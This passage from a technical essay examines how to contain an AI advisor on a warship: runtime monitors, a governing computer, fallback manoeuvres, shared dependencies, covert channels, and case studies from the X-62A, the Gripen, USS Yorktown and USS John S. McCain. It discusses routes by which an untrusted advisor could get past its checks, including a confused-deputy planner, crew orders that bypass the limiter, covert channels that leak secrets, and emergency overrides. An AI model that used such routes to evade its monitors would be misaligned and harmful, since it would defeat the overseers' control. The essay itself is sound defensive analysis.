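Without a margin, this is 12 × 10 + 600 = 720 metres. The margin has to cover what this sum leaves out. A current of one metre per second from astern adds about 60 metres during the one-minute manoeuvre. The bow may be 50 metres ahead of the antenna that fixes the ship's position, and the chart and the position might together be wrong by 40 metres. These assumed figures add 150 metres, so the monitor should act at 870 metres.

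A monitor has to act while the vehicle can still recover, which is usually well before anything looks wrong. At 700 metres from the shoal, the frigate is still in deep water and her depth sounder shows nothing unusual, but it is too late for a turn to save her. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has broken no limit because it hasn't hit the wall yet, but a crash is already certain.

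If the fallback were to call the officer and wait 30 seconds for a response, the ship would travel another 360 metres in that time, and the monitor would have to act at about 1,230 metres. In a narrow strait, that would mean calling her constantly. An automatic first response followed by a handover to a person is better because it doesn't require the extra 360 metres.

A coast is rarely a straight line across the bow, so a real monitor would need more than one fixed distance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that simulates the fallback as the vehicle moves. Applied to the frigate, it would repeat these steps every second:

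1. Predict where the ship will be after one more second on the requested course.
2. Simulate the fallback turn from there, including the ten-second delay.
3. Check that the whole simulated track lies in deep water and ends in a state that the ship can maintain, such as a course along the channel.
4. If it does, allow one more second. If not, start the fallback now.

The monitor permits each second of travel only after finding a safe turn from the point where that second ends, so the ship always has a safe turn available, provided the simulation is accurate. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to errors.

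The designers must also decide when the fallback ends. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the ship is back inside the limit. If the advisor's course is still in force, the ship will head back towards the shoal and zigzag along the limit. A latched system keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as the officer taking the helm. Latching seems better for a ship, though a false alarm then takes longer to undo.

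### AI agents on the X-62A

Most of the public evidence about runtime assurance for AI comes from aircraft. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight controls. AI agents from four developers first flew it in December 2022 in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A safety pilot was aboard, and the adversaries and weapons were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but some differences between the live flights and the simulations.

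The aircraft has a monitor that engineers first proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged when the school installed AI. The monitor checks over 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described the experience as disconcerting, because things still look bad at first "but then they slowly get better". He also said that no test carried more risk than ordinary F-16 flying. Gray's employer ran the tests, but he was also a safety pilot in them.

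Experiments on this aircraft and a Learjet stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the planes can handle, so that the safety pilot can take over and recover if a test goes wrong, according to the hazard analysis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022). The frigate's extra 150 metres serve the same purpose.

In 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A in dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The programme involved 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. Kohler, who writes for the Air Force, does not say who won or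 whether any automatic trips occurred.

The unused switch is encouraging but weak evidence about the monitor. The AI may have stayed well inside the limits, so the dogfights did not test the monitor. Or the automatic trips may have acted before a pilot needed to. A proper test of the monitor would require someone to try to break the limits.

A later series of flights did that with a human pilot in place of an AI. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a limiter that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It blends two commands instead of switching between them:

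command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command.

The fallback is a level 180-degree turn. The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback still works. Over five flights, the pilot tried to cross altitude limits, enter forbidden airspace and pull more g than permitted. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points.

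The paper also reports flaws. The aircraft exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g because the limiter used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth. The limiter also intervened earlier than necessary. These are the designers' own results, and Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of technology, but the paper gives enough detail about the errors to be useful. A ship's designers should expect similar errors in their own models and allow for them.

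Blending would need care on a ship. If the advisor's course turns to starboard around a shoal and the fallback turns to port, an equal mix of the two keeps the ship heading straight for the shoal. The fallback gets more weight as the ship nears the limit, so she should still turn in time if the model is accurate, but she has less room if it isn't.

In April 2026 the school flew two more programmes. In HAVE HEAT, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards another aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, reports 27 intercepts over eight flights in *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* also attributes the count to the company and identifies the target as a crewed T-38 jet. HAVE HOLIDAYS is closer to the frigate's problem because it tested safety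 rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for those rules.

The flights show that a navy can let an unverified AI control a fast vehicle if the navy trusts the monitor and the fallback. A frigate moves far more slowly than a fighter, which would give everyone more time to react. But the X-62A flies over a test range, where it can recover by levelling off in empty sky, and its pilot's main task is to take over. A frigate in a strait has shallow water and other ships around her, and her officer of the watch has other work to do.

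### AI inside the Gripen E

In 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab installed an AI agent called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, in a Gripen E fighter. According to Saab (2025), the agent flew complex manoeuvres on three flights and told the pilot when to fire at targets beyond visual range. The third flight, on 3 June, was against a real Gripen D, and the team tested Centaur by varying the starting distances and speeds and cutting off command-and-control data.

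The X-62A is an experimental aircraft with a monitor built for risky tests, whereas Saab says it flew Centaur on a standard Gripen E. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the head of Saab's Gripen business as saying that Centaur ran "in the heart of the avionics platform" and not on a stand-alone computer. It communicated with the sensors and the flight control system. Felstead reports that the Gripen's design keeps rapid software updates completely separate from flight control, which is why the aircraft could fly with Centaur outside military test ranges.

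On this account, Centaur sends commands to flight control software that it cannot change, and the boundary lies between the two. Sha describes a similar arrangement on other aircraft, where a flight guidance system certified to Level C steers an autopilot certified to Level A, the strictest level. Saab claims only that the software is separate, which does not establish that the flight control software has its own certificate or which of Centaur's commands it would refuse.

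Nearly everything public about these flights comes from the makers. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* notes that Saab owns 5 per cent of Helsing and that the Swedish state paid for the project. The flights are good evidence that a company can integrate such an agent quickly, since Saab's head of advanced programmes says the main work took eight weeks. But the published accounts describe no attempt to make Centaur issue a dangerous command, so the flights provide little evidence about containment.

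This division of work is still useful for the frigate. Centaur could steer the aircraft, but the pilot fired the weapons. The frigate's permission table is stricter on steering and similar on weapons. The frigate's design also puts a governing computer in front of the autopilot. The ship needs one because the autopilot can refuse an excessive rudder angle but would normally accept a gentle turn towards a shoal.

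### The argument for a governing computer

Designers who rely on a governing computer are making an argument, usually without writing it down:

1. Every path from the advisor to the core ship systems passes through the governing computer.
2. The computer's rules capture what is unsafe.
3. The computer is more reliable than the advisor.
4. Whenever it refuses or takes over, it has a safe fallback.
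5. Therefore the advisor cannot endanger the ship through those systems, whatever it does.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the assurance does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so engineers need not repeat the safety verification when that controller changes. If the argument holds, a navy could update its advisor without reopening the safety case for steering, which would be a large benefit. But the argument's premises are not equally secure, and they are weaker for weapons than for steering.

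### Does every path pass through it?

On the frigate, the advisor could bypass the main computer's check through the route planner, which can send courses to the autopilot. The planner would act as a confused deputy, using its own access to send the advisor's course. The repairs to the planner close that path, but a later installation could open another.

The advisor can also influence the ship's course through the crew. The officer's helm orders bypass the governing computer, so if she reads the advisor's recommendation and orders the turn herself, nothing checks it. A limiter that also covered her orders would close this gap. The technology exists. Singletary and colleagues' limiter supervised a human pilot, and another system, Auto GCAS, already overrides F-16 pilots to prevent them from hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn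 in May 2016 and went into a dive. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

If the limiter also applied to the officer's orders, a fault in it could stop the officer from steering, which the bypass prevents. A reasonable compromise is to enforce the limits on the advisor's requests and only sound an alarm when the officer's own order would break them. An alarm would not have saved the unconscious student, but a ship's bridge normally has more than one person to hear it.

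### Do the rules capture what is unsafe?

Engineers can write good rules about depth, speed and rudder angle because these are physical quantities that a chart or sensor supplies. But in the strait, the water to starboard was deep enough, so a governing computer that read the same radar tracks as the advisor would have approved the turn towards the fishing boats.

Tactical recommendations are even harder to check. Sha's sorting example works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. There is no comparably easy check for a recommendation to turn away from two fast craft. The turn is wise if they are attackers, pointless if they are smugglers, and harmful if it leads the frigate towards a second group. A checker that could distinguish these cases would have to do most of the advisor's job.

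*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the same limitation in cars. Earlier safety filters mostly check whether the car will hit something or leave the road. The framework also checks whether a high-level command still lets the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A frigate could have similar rules about fuel and assigned waters. These rules would catch more mistakes, but a turn can satisfy all of them and still be bad tactics.

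A strict rule may forbid a safe turn. If the frigate is in the middle of a channel 1,000 metres wide and turns 40 degrees towards one bank, the bank is about 780 metres away along her new course (500 ÷ sin 40°). A simple rule with an 870-metre limit would forbid the turn, even if the advisor requested it for only 15 seconds. The simulation method might allow it, because turning back by 40 degrees takes less room than turning away from a shoal dead ahead. But the simulation needs models of the ship and the current, and much more code.

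Needless interventions can also lead a crew to abandon the system. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The designers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to keep the system from acting before an alert pilot would. One pilot warned that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. A frigate's crew would likewise soon stop trusting a limiter that turned the ship away from shoals that weren't there.

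### Is it more reliable than the advisor?

A short program that compares a position with a chart is almost certainly more reliable at that task than a large trained model. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on a 2001 paper by Sha, summarises the reasoning: several different versions of a program may or may not improve reliability, and the key is a simple, reliable core that looks after the critical functions.

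The governing computer's program is hard to keep simple. It starts with checks on depth and speed, then somebody adds traffic rules, a ranking of competing orders, and a model of likely threats. Each addition catches some errors but makes the program harder to verify, until it is no longer small enough to analyse completely, as a reference monitor must be. Giving the job to a second AI that understands tactics would not solve the problem, because someone would then have to verify that AI.

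Canadian regulation requires nuclear power plants to separate their safety systems completely from their control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, and rules in other countries are similar. On the frigate, the limiter matters most, so it should not run on a main computer that does everything. The equivalent separation would be to run it on its own small computer and keep the arbiter, which has to know about many programs, somewhere else.

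Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to use a planner without verifying it. The planner may propose escape routes, as long as a simple monitor checks each one and the ship keeps the last route that passed. If the planner then fails, the ship follows that route. This suits a rocky coast, where a safe track is hard to find but easy to check. It doesn't help with tactics, where checking a proposal is the hard part.

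Even a correct program gives wrong answers if its input is wrong. An error in the navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The frigate's limiter should likewise stop steering if it loses a reliable position, and the gatekeeper should reject the advisor's requests until a reliable position is restored. If the advisor and the governing computer use the same faulty heading and neither detects the error, both will be wrong, which is a common-cause failure.

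The governing computer also creates a new danger. It can send commands to the rudder and engines, so an attacker who controls it gains more than one who controls the advisor. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to consider first whether a simpler arrangement would do, since runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and ways to attack the system. The frigate's designers could, for example, remove the advisor's ability to request turns and have officers enter every course by hand. That would bring back typing errors, but a navy that considers them rare and easy to notice could reasonably do without the link.

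### Is there a safe fallback?

The right fallback depends on whether the main computer acts as a gatekeeper or a limiter. A gatekeeper that refuses a request leaves the ship on the course her officer last ordered, which is as safe as it was before the request. A limiter acts when the present course has become dangerous, so it needs a safer action to take instead. Hobbs and colleagues list the fallbacks for other vehicles: cars stop, aeroplanes circle, and spacecraft enter a safe orbit. A ship in open water can slow down, turn away from the hazard, and wait for an officer.

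In the strait the choice is harder, because escaping one hazard may lead into another. If there is a shoal ahead, turning to port takes the frigate towards the fast craft and turning to starboard takes her towards the fishing boats. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle several limits at once. A modular system deals with the most urgent limit first and may break another. An integrated system looks for a manoeuvre that stays within all of them, but it costs much more and takes longer to build. For the frigate, the modular version might rank the shoal above the fast craft because the shoal is certain to do damage and the craft may be harmless, but a captain who has just seen one of the craft open fire would disagree with that ranking.

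A warship under attack has no safe fallback state. If she stops, she becomes an easier target. If she holds her course, an incoming missile can predict her position more easily, and if she turns, her own structure may block the radar or launcher she needs. The problem is worse for weapons, because refusing to fire is safe if the contact is an airliner but fatal if it is a missile, and the fallback program would have to distinguish between them. The argument for a governing computer therefore fails at its fourth premise for weapon release, which is another reason to give the advisor no path to the launchers, rather than a path with a check on it.

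For steering, the crew can choose a fallback in advance for each situation. On a quiet passage, the limiter could slow the ship and turn it away from danger. In a fight, it could reject the advisor's requests, sound an alarm and leave the helm to the officer, because a grounding may then be a smaller risk than an unexpected turn. The governing computer would need a switch to set which situation applies, and that switch would become one of the most sensitive controls on the bridge.

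## Shared dependencies and forgotten connections

The frigate's advisor now has its own server and network zone, and a governing computer sits between it and the rudder. But these machines draw power from the same switchboard and cold water from the same chillers, and the same few sailors maintain them. A network diagram leaves most of this out because it only shows where messages travel. The designers also need a list of every dependency that supposedly separate systems share.

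Any item on that list can let a fault spread from one system to another. Some can also carry commands between them, which is worse because whoever controls one system can then operate the other.

| Shared item | How a fault spreads on the frigate | Can commands pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One tripped breaker stops the advisor and the governing computer | Only if a program can operate the breakers |
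| Cooling | A failed pump overheats both computer rooms | Only if a program can operate the pumps |
| Clock and position signals | Every program uses the same wrong time or position | Not directly, but a false position can turn the ship |
| Sensors | The advisor and the governing computer miss the same fishing boat | Not directly, but a false contact can set off an automatic rule |
| Displays | The advisor's window covers an alarm | Yes, if one program both shows advice and takes orders |
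| Processors | A busy program delays the others | Yes, if the partitions between programs fail |
| Update server | One bad update breaks programs in several zones | Yes |
| Maintenance laptop | It carries a damaged file from one zone to the next | Yes |
| Administrators | One person makes the same mistake in two firewalls | Yes |

Shared cooling is an easily overlooked risk because an AI server gives off more heat the harder it works. If the advisor's server is beside the combat management system and the chillers have little spare capacity, a heavy workload on the server could overheat the nearby equipment until it shuts down to prevent damage. This would probably happen in a battle, when the advisor has the most contacts to assess.

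An autopilot that follows a planned track continually compares the ship's position with that track, so a false position can turn the ship. If an enemy's transmitter makes the ship appear 200 metres to port of the track, the autopilot steers to starboard to get back, and the enemy has changed the ship's course without access to any computer aboard. Inertial units like those on French frigates reduce this risk.

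The update server deserves the most attention. If the frigate's maintenance account uses one server for every zone, anyone who takes over that server can replace the software on the advisor, the governing computer and the autopilot. The advisor's frequent updates would also bring people and new files to the server every few days. A separate update server for the advisor costs little and removes this connection between the advisor and the other systems.

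### USS Yorktown, September 1997

The American cruiser Yorktown is the clearest public case of a small fault stopping a warship. It was the test ship for Smart Ship, a US Navy programme to run ships with fewer sailors. According to Route Fifty's *PCs let crew of USS Yorktown run a tight ship* (1997), 30 rugged PCs, linked to a server by one fibre-optic network, ran the bridge and monitored engineering, maintenance and damage control. A separate network connected more than 80 office PCs for e-mail and other work. The Navy had therefore separated e-mail from the engines but connected most of the ship's control systems to each other.

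Among its benefits, this arrangement cut the bridge watch from 13 sailors to three. Rhea (1998) reports in *Smart ship* that the motor-control system also began taking orders from the automated system over the fibre-optic network, instead of from the engine room.

On 21 September 1997 the ship was manoeuvring off Cape Charles, Virginia. A fuel valve was closed, but the monitoring software did not show it as closed. A petty officer tried to correct this by calibrating the valve and entered a zero in a database field, according to Route Fifty's *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN*. A program then tried to divide by that zero. According to a memo by Vice Admiral Henry Giffin, described in Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water*, the database then overflowed and crashed every console on the network, along with the remote terminals, and the ship lost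 control of her propulsion.

Fleet officials said the ship was dead in the water for about two hours and 45 minutes. The software's maker, CAE, gave the crew a workaround that let them restart the whole control system. The crew later learned that changing the zero to any other number restored everything.

The prototype lacked a check that would normally have rejected the zero. Captain Richard Rushton, who commanded the ship until June 1997, said the Navy had deliberately left out such safeguards until the wiring was complete. Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* reports that CAE installed the system in eight months, rather than the typical three years or so, and that the ship went to sea without the formal testing and certification that CAE's products normally receive. The crew also had a maintenance terminal, which CAE would not normally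 provide, for making adjustments before final commissioning.

Yorktown had already lost propulsion twice to similar overflows between July 1995 and June 1997, according to Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998), though the crew recognised the cause and recovered quickly. Yet a Navy assessment in March 1997 noted no major deficiencies. Two days before the September crash, the Atlantic Fleet's surface force reported to Washington that the ship met all mission requirements. The final report, which the fleet's commander in chief approved in October, did not mention the crash.

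### The dispute over the cause

Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced the fleet's control systems, blamed the operating system, Windows NT. Ron Redman, a deputy technical director in the Aegis programme office, also said that NT had caused shutdowns aboard Yorktown. Microsoft denied this and blamed the ship's administrators and programmers. The Navy officer leading an official inquiry leaned towards "a basic programming problem", and other officials later called it human error. CAE said that NT did not contribute and that newer versions of CAE's own software would have rejected the zero, a claim that also promoted those versions.

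The crew brought every terminal back by replacing one number, which indicates that the number was keeping them down and supports the programming explanation. The repair does not settle whether the operating system should have stopped one program's error from disabling 27 terminals. "Human error" explains even less, because it accounts for the zero but not for its effect on the terminals. The inquiry's report was due in late 1998, but public copies are hard to find.

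Witnesses also disagree about how the ship got home. DiGiorgio said it needed a tow and two days of repairs at the pier. Its captain at the time, Commander Eric Sweigard, said it returned under its own power, and Rushton said it used its emergency power units. Rushton had left the ship by then, so Sweigard was better placed to know.

All these accounts agree that nobody ordered the engines to stop. The petty officer was correcting a valve reading, and the engines could stop without any program having permission to command them. In Miller's terms, permission to edit one database field carried authority over the ship's propulsion, but a permission table would have listed only the field.

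The case is limited evidence about advisors because the faulty database belonged to the machinery control system itself. A boundary around that system would not have kept the zero out, although it could have protected consoles elsewhere. DiGiorgio saw "very little segregation of error" between computers that shared bad data, and an advisor could spread errors in the same way if other systems used its output.

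On the frigate, the advisor's requests to the governing computer include a speed, which can be zero because a captain may want to stop. Suppose the governing computer estimates the time to the nearest shoal by dividing the distance by the requested speed. A request to stop then makes it divide by zero. If its programmers did not allow for this, a valid request from the advisor crashes the program that is supposed to screen the advisor's requests.

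If the governing computer crashes, the officer can still steer, because her orders bypass it. But if the limiter runs on the same computer, it crashes too, and the ship loses its automatic protection against shoals. Restricting requests to fixed fields does not prevent such a crash, so the receiving program must also handle every value that fits in a field.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when a single event defeats several safeguards at once. People often justify using two barriers by multiplying their failure rates, but this only works if the barriers fail independently.

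Suppose the gatekeeper and the limiter run on separate computers, and each would fail to stop a dangerous course once in 1,000 deployments. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same deployment once in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Both barriers use the same chart and the same position signal. If each barrier fails once in 1,000 times, and 5% of those failures come from a shared cause that also defeats the other, then shared causes defeat both barriers 50 times in a million. Coincidental failures of both add about one more. The combined failure rate is therefore about 50 times the one in a million found by multiplying the two rates, even though 95% of each barrier's failures are still independent.

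The 5% is an assumption, but it helps to compare possible improvements:

| Change | Both barriers fail, per million deployments |
|---|---|
| Fully independent barriers | 1 |
| 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| Add a third barrier with the same shared causes | 50 |
| Cut the shared failures to 1% | 11 |
| Halve each barrier's independent failures, leave the shared ones | 50 |

Adding a third barrier hardly helps if it uses the same wrong chart as the first two. Better testing of each barrier's own software also does little if it doesn't address the shared causes of failure. A second source of depth data, such as the ship's own sounder, would help more, though a sounder that measures only straight down cannot detect a shoal ahead.

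A navy cannot measure the shared percentage at sea. In this example, a shared failure happens once in 20,000 deployments, so a fleet that makes 40 deployments a year would wait about 500 years for one. Engineers have to estimate the percentage by looking for parts the barriers share, and they can easily overlook one. The calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance. An enemy who knows that both barriers use satellite navigation will jam or falsify that signal, and the 5% figure will no longer apply.

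### Information that no permission table lists

Shared resources can also carry information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program somebody else wrote. Access controls can keep the program out of the customer's other files. The confinement problem is how to stop it from passing on the data it was allowed to read.

Lampson sorts the leaks into three kinds. The program may leave data in storage that others can read, hide it in a legitimate output such as the bill for its services, or send it through a covert channel, which is something that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can detect the change in performance. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early shared computer system, describes a version in which one program fills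 a table of limited size and another checks whether it is full. A permission table lists files and devices, but not how busy the computer is.

On a warship, a hidden channel between programs on the same computer is mainly a threat to secrets. The advisor may read intelligence on the positions of enemy submarines. If it shares a computer with an unclassified program that sends data ashore, it could leak a position to that program, and even a very slow leak could do harm. A latitude and longitude to the nearest 100 metres take up 37 bits, so a channel that carries one bit per second could send them in less than a minute.

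Steering is much safer from such channels because they need a receiver that monitors the shared resource and decodes its changes. The autopilot does not measure how busy the advisor's computer is, so no pattern of activity there can become a helm order. An enemy would first have to plant a receiving program on the autopilot's side, and that program could probably turn the ship without the advisor.

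Lampson also notes that a program that works badly leaves wrong results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. An officer will notice within seconds if the ship turns unexpectedly, but she may never learn that a submarine's position has reached the enemy.

His simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call on any other program. He calls this impractical, because even reading a file or waiting for processor time can reveal something. He also proposes masking, where whoever runs the program decides in advance what outsiders can observe. On the frigate, the advisor could get the same slice of processor time every second whether it needed it or not. This wastes capacity on a quiet night and may delay advice in a fight. A less wasteful option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate, although the submarine example shows how low that limit must be.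 A navy worried about secrets would do better to give the advisor its own server, as the frigate's designers did for other reasons.

### How separation erodes

A ship can leave the yard with every boundary in place and lose some of them within a year. Suppose a contractor needs recordings from both machinery control and the combat system to investigate a fault. In port, he connects his laptop to both networks, joining the two zones for an afternoon. If he expects to return, he may leave a cable and a small switch behind a panel. The ship sails, another contractor gets the next job, and nobody aboard knows about the cable.

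New features open connections more slowly. Suppose operations room staff ask to see engine temperatures on the advisor's display. Machinery control already sends engine power readings over a one-way link, but that link has no field for temperatures, so an installer adds an ordinary network connection "until the next refit". Each request is reasonable on its own, and the person who approves it sees only that request. Yorktown's maintenance terminal was also a temporary tool that the ship took to sea.

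Unrecorded changes cause particular trouble in a class of similar ships, because technicians apply what they know about one ship to the next. Rear Admiral Danelle Barrett, then the US Navy's director of cybersecurity, said in AFCEA's *U.S. Navy Programs Shore Up Cybersecurity* that each ship's networks may differ slightly despite efforts to standardise them. She added that systems within each ship are connected for maintenance and monitoring. An inspector who checks one frigate closely and then certifies its sister ships from the same diagram may therefore miss a link that exists on only one of them.

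The cruisers of Yorktown's class show how such differences arise. The Navy hired Litton to put a new control system on them, but *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'* (Walsh, 2001) reports that the first installation took 70 weeks instead of nine. The Navy then cut the programme short. Two ships had the system, Litton was to finish two more, and the Navy had options for another four, so at most eight of the 27 cruisers would have had Litton's version. Yorktown had CAE's prototype, and the others would have had older or scaled-down controls. A technician moving between these ships could not assume that a cable did the same job on each.

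A system that people believe is separate may also have been connected from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that misconfigured test environments for its AI models had internet access, although both the company and its testing partner believed they were isolated. A ship's builder and its software supplier could make the same mistake if each assumed the other had checked the boundary.

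### Remedies and their limits

The basic remedy is an inventory of every connection aboard. Engineers should make it by following cables and reading configurations, then compare it with the diagram, since copying the diagram would repeat its mistakes. For each connection, they should record its purpose, its owner and the date when someone must remove or renew it. The inventory should also include shared power, cooling and update servers. Each ship needs her own inventory because ships of the same class differ. Even a perfect inventory starts going out of date at the next contractor visit, and no inventory can list every covert channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

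Independent equipment reduces common-cause failures if it lets the ship operate without whatever has failed. Yorktown had uninterruptible power supplies, which keep computers running through a power cut, but they could not help when the fault was a zero in a database. Litton's design had five routes for data through the ship, in case fire or an explosion cut some of them, but all five would deliver the same zero. If Rushton's account is right, the emergency power units did help, because they could move the ship without the failed control system.

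For the frigate, local controls at the steering gear and a separate battery for the governing computer are probably worth their weight. A second radar of a different type would also help, but it would cost far more and need space on a crowded mast.

Barrett, by contrast, argues for shared infrastructure because each extra device gives attackers another target and makes the ship more vulnerable. She is partly right, since a crew can maintain one server more easily than five. But when that one server fails, everything on it fails too. A sensible compromise is to let systems share equipment if losing them together would be tolerable, as with the advisor and the chart display, and to keep the limiter and the local steering controls apart.

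Removing connections can be better than guarding them. After Litton's programme ended, Navy officials decided to drop at least one new fibre-optic network and keep the old copper loop, because the ships did not pass enough signals to need more. They also concluded that the cruisers did not need the planned 34 consoles that could both monitor and control the machinery. A console that only displays data leaves fewer ways for a mistake or an intruder to affect the engines.

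Change control means that a second person must review and record any change to a connection or program before it is made. This can miss changes to data. The Navy had frozen Yorktown's software configuration on 2 May 1997, more than four months before the crash, but the petty officer changed only data. Calibration values, chart corrections and firewall rules therefore also need review, along with automatic checks that reject impossible values.

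Reviewing changes quickly enough is the harder problem. Barrett described a Navy effort called Compile to Combat in 24 Hours, which aims to deliver new software within a day. If a review takes three weeks, people will make changes without one. On the frigate, only a new link between zones has to wait for port, but even that wait will be unpopular when the link would be useful the next day.

Monitoring can catch some of what inventories and reviews miss. If the inventory lists no connection between the advisor and the steering gear but a monitor records a message between them, someone can look for the undocumented link. The US Navy's SABER equipment does this kind of monitoring, but according to NAVSEA it was on only 30 of a planned 90 ships in April 2026. A monitor also needs a connection to each network it monitors, so it becomes another shared dependency, and a carelessly built one could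 connect the zones it is supposed to protect.

Barrett wants tools that respond automatically as well, because people cannot keep up with attacks at network speed. A tool that can cut a link during an attack can also cut it after a false alarm, and if it protects several zones, one bad rule could isolate them all at once. On the frigate, the tool could cut the advisor's links automatically, since the crew can do without advice for a while, but only warn the crew about links that steering or propulsion needs. Network monitoring would probably not have prevented the Yorktown crash, because the petty officer was an authorised user entering an ordinary number at his assigned terminal.

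## Emergency overrides that widen the advisor's permissions

An override is a deliberate, authorised relaxation of a limit in an emergency. On the frigate, it could let the advisor turn the ship without an officer's acceptance when nobody is left to give it.

A fault can also relax a limit without anyone deciding to, for example when a governing computer fails in a way that lets every request through. A bypass is a route around the limit, left either by design, like the officer's own helm orders, or by neglect, like a contractor's forgotten cable. A normal change of mode, such as switching on an engagement rule, is something the designers expected crews to do routinely. An emergency setting can become a normal mode if a crew uses it often enough.

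### Battle short

Warships have long had overrides for their equipment. One is battle short, a setting that keeps a machine running in combat by bypassing the interlocks that would shut it down in unsafe conditions. The name comes from bridging, or "shorting", a fuse before a fight. If sailors replace the fuse on a gun's motor with a copper bar, a blown fuse can't stop the motor while the ship is under fire, though the motor may burn out.

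NATO's glossary of munitions safety defines battle short as the capability to bypass certain safety features so that they do not interrupt a mission. The Department of Defense's *General Requirements for Electronic Equipment Specifications* (MIL-STD-2036A, 1993) also defines the term and lists it under survivability in the requirements for mission-critical ship equipment. It has separate entries for activating battle short, indicating that it is on, and indicating a catastrophic fault. A handbook later replaced the standard, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-2036A* (1993).

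Computers can have the setting too. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes a switch that keeps a computer powered even when it overheats. Some computers also sound a horn to warn of the heat. If the advisor's server had such a switch, the crew could keep getting advice after a chiller failed. But hot electronics make more errors, and the server would continue to heat the equipment beside it.

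The practice implies that a crew in combat may switch off any limit that can be switched off. The frigate's designers should therefore work out what the advisor could reach with each of these limits off, as well as with all of them on.

Battle short is a weak precedent for giving the advisor more permissions, though, because a gun motor without its fuse still does the same job, and the main risk is to the motor. Giving the advisor control of the rudder would add a new job and put the whole ship at risk.

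### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The accident shows what can happen when a crew relaxes the rules on who may steer, though no AI was involved.

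The crew could steer the ship from five stations. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, two sailors had to press buttons to acknowledge a transfer of steering, Miller, Rose and colleagues reported for the news organisation ProPublica. In backup manual mode, any station could take control without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it, according to *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. There was a sound reason for this, since sailors elsewhere would need to take over without waiting for approval if an attack destroyed the bridge.

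The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, ordered backup mode at about 04:36 that morning, when the ship was not under attack. He did so because he had lost faith in the system, which had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering. He often used backup mode and believed it gave him more direct control. According to Miller and colleagues, neither he nor even the Navy clearly understood the danger of losing the built-in safeguards.

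At about 05:20 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, and ordered a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over speed control. Steering also moved to the lee helm. The NTSB, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, said this transfer was unintentional and probably made unilaterally at the lee helm. The three sailors nearby all denied touching anything that could have caused it.

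The helmsman turned the wheel, saw no effect and reported a loss of steering. The equipment was working, but the sailor beside him had control of it without knowing it. Each man's screen showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text.

The rudder returned to centre during the transfer. The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The captain ordered a lower speed, but the throttles were no longer linked and the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which tightened the turn.

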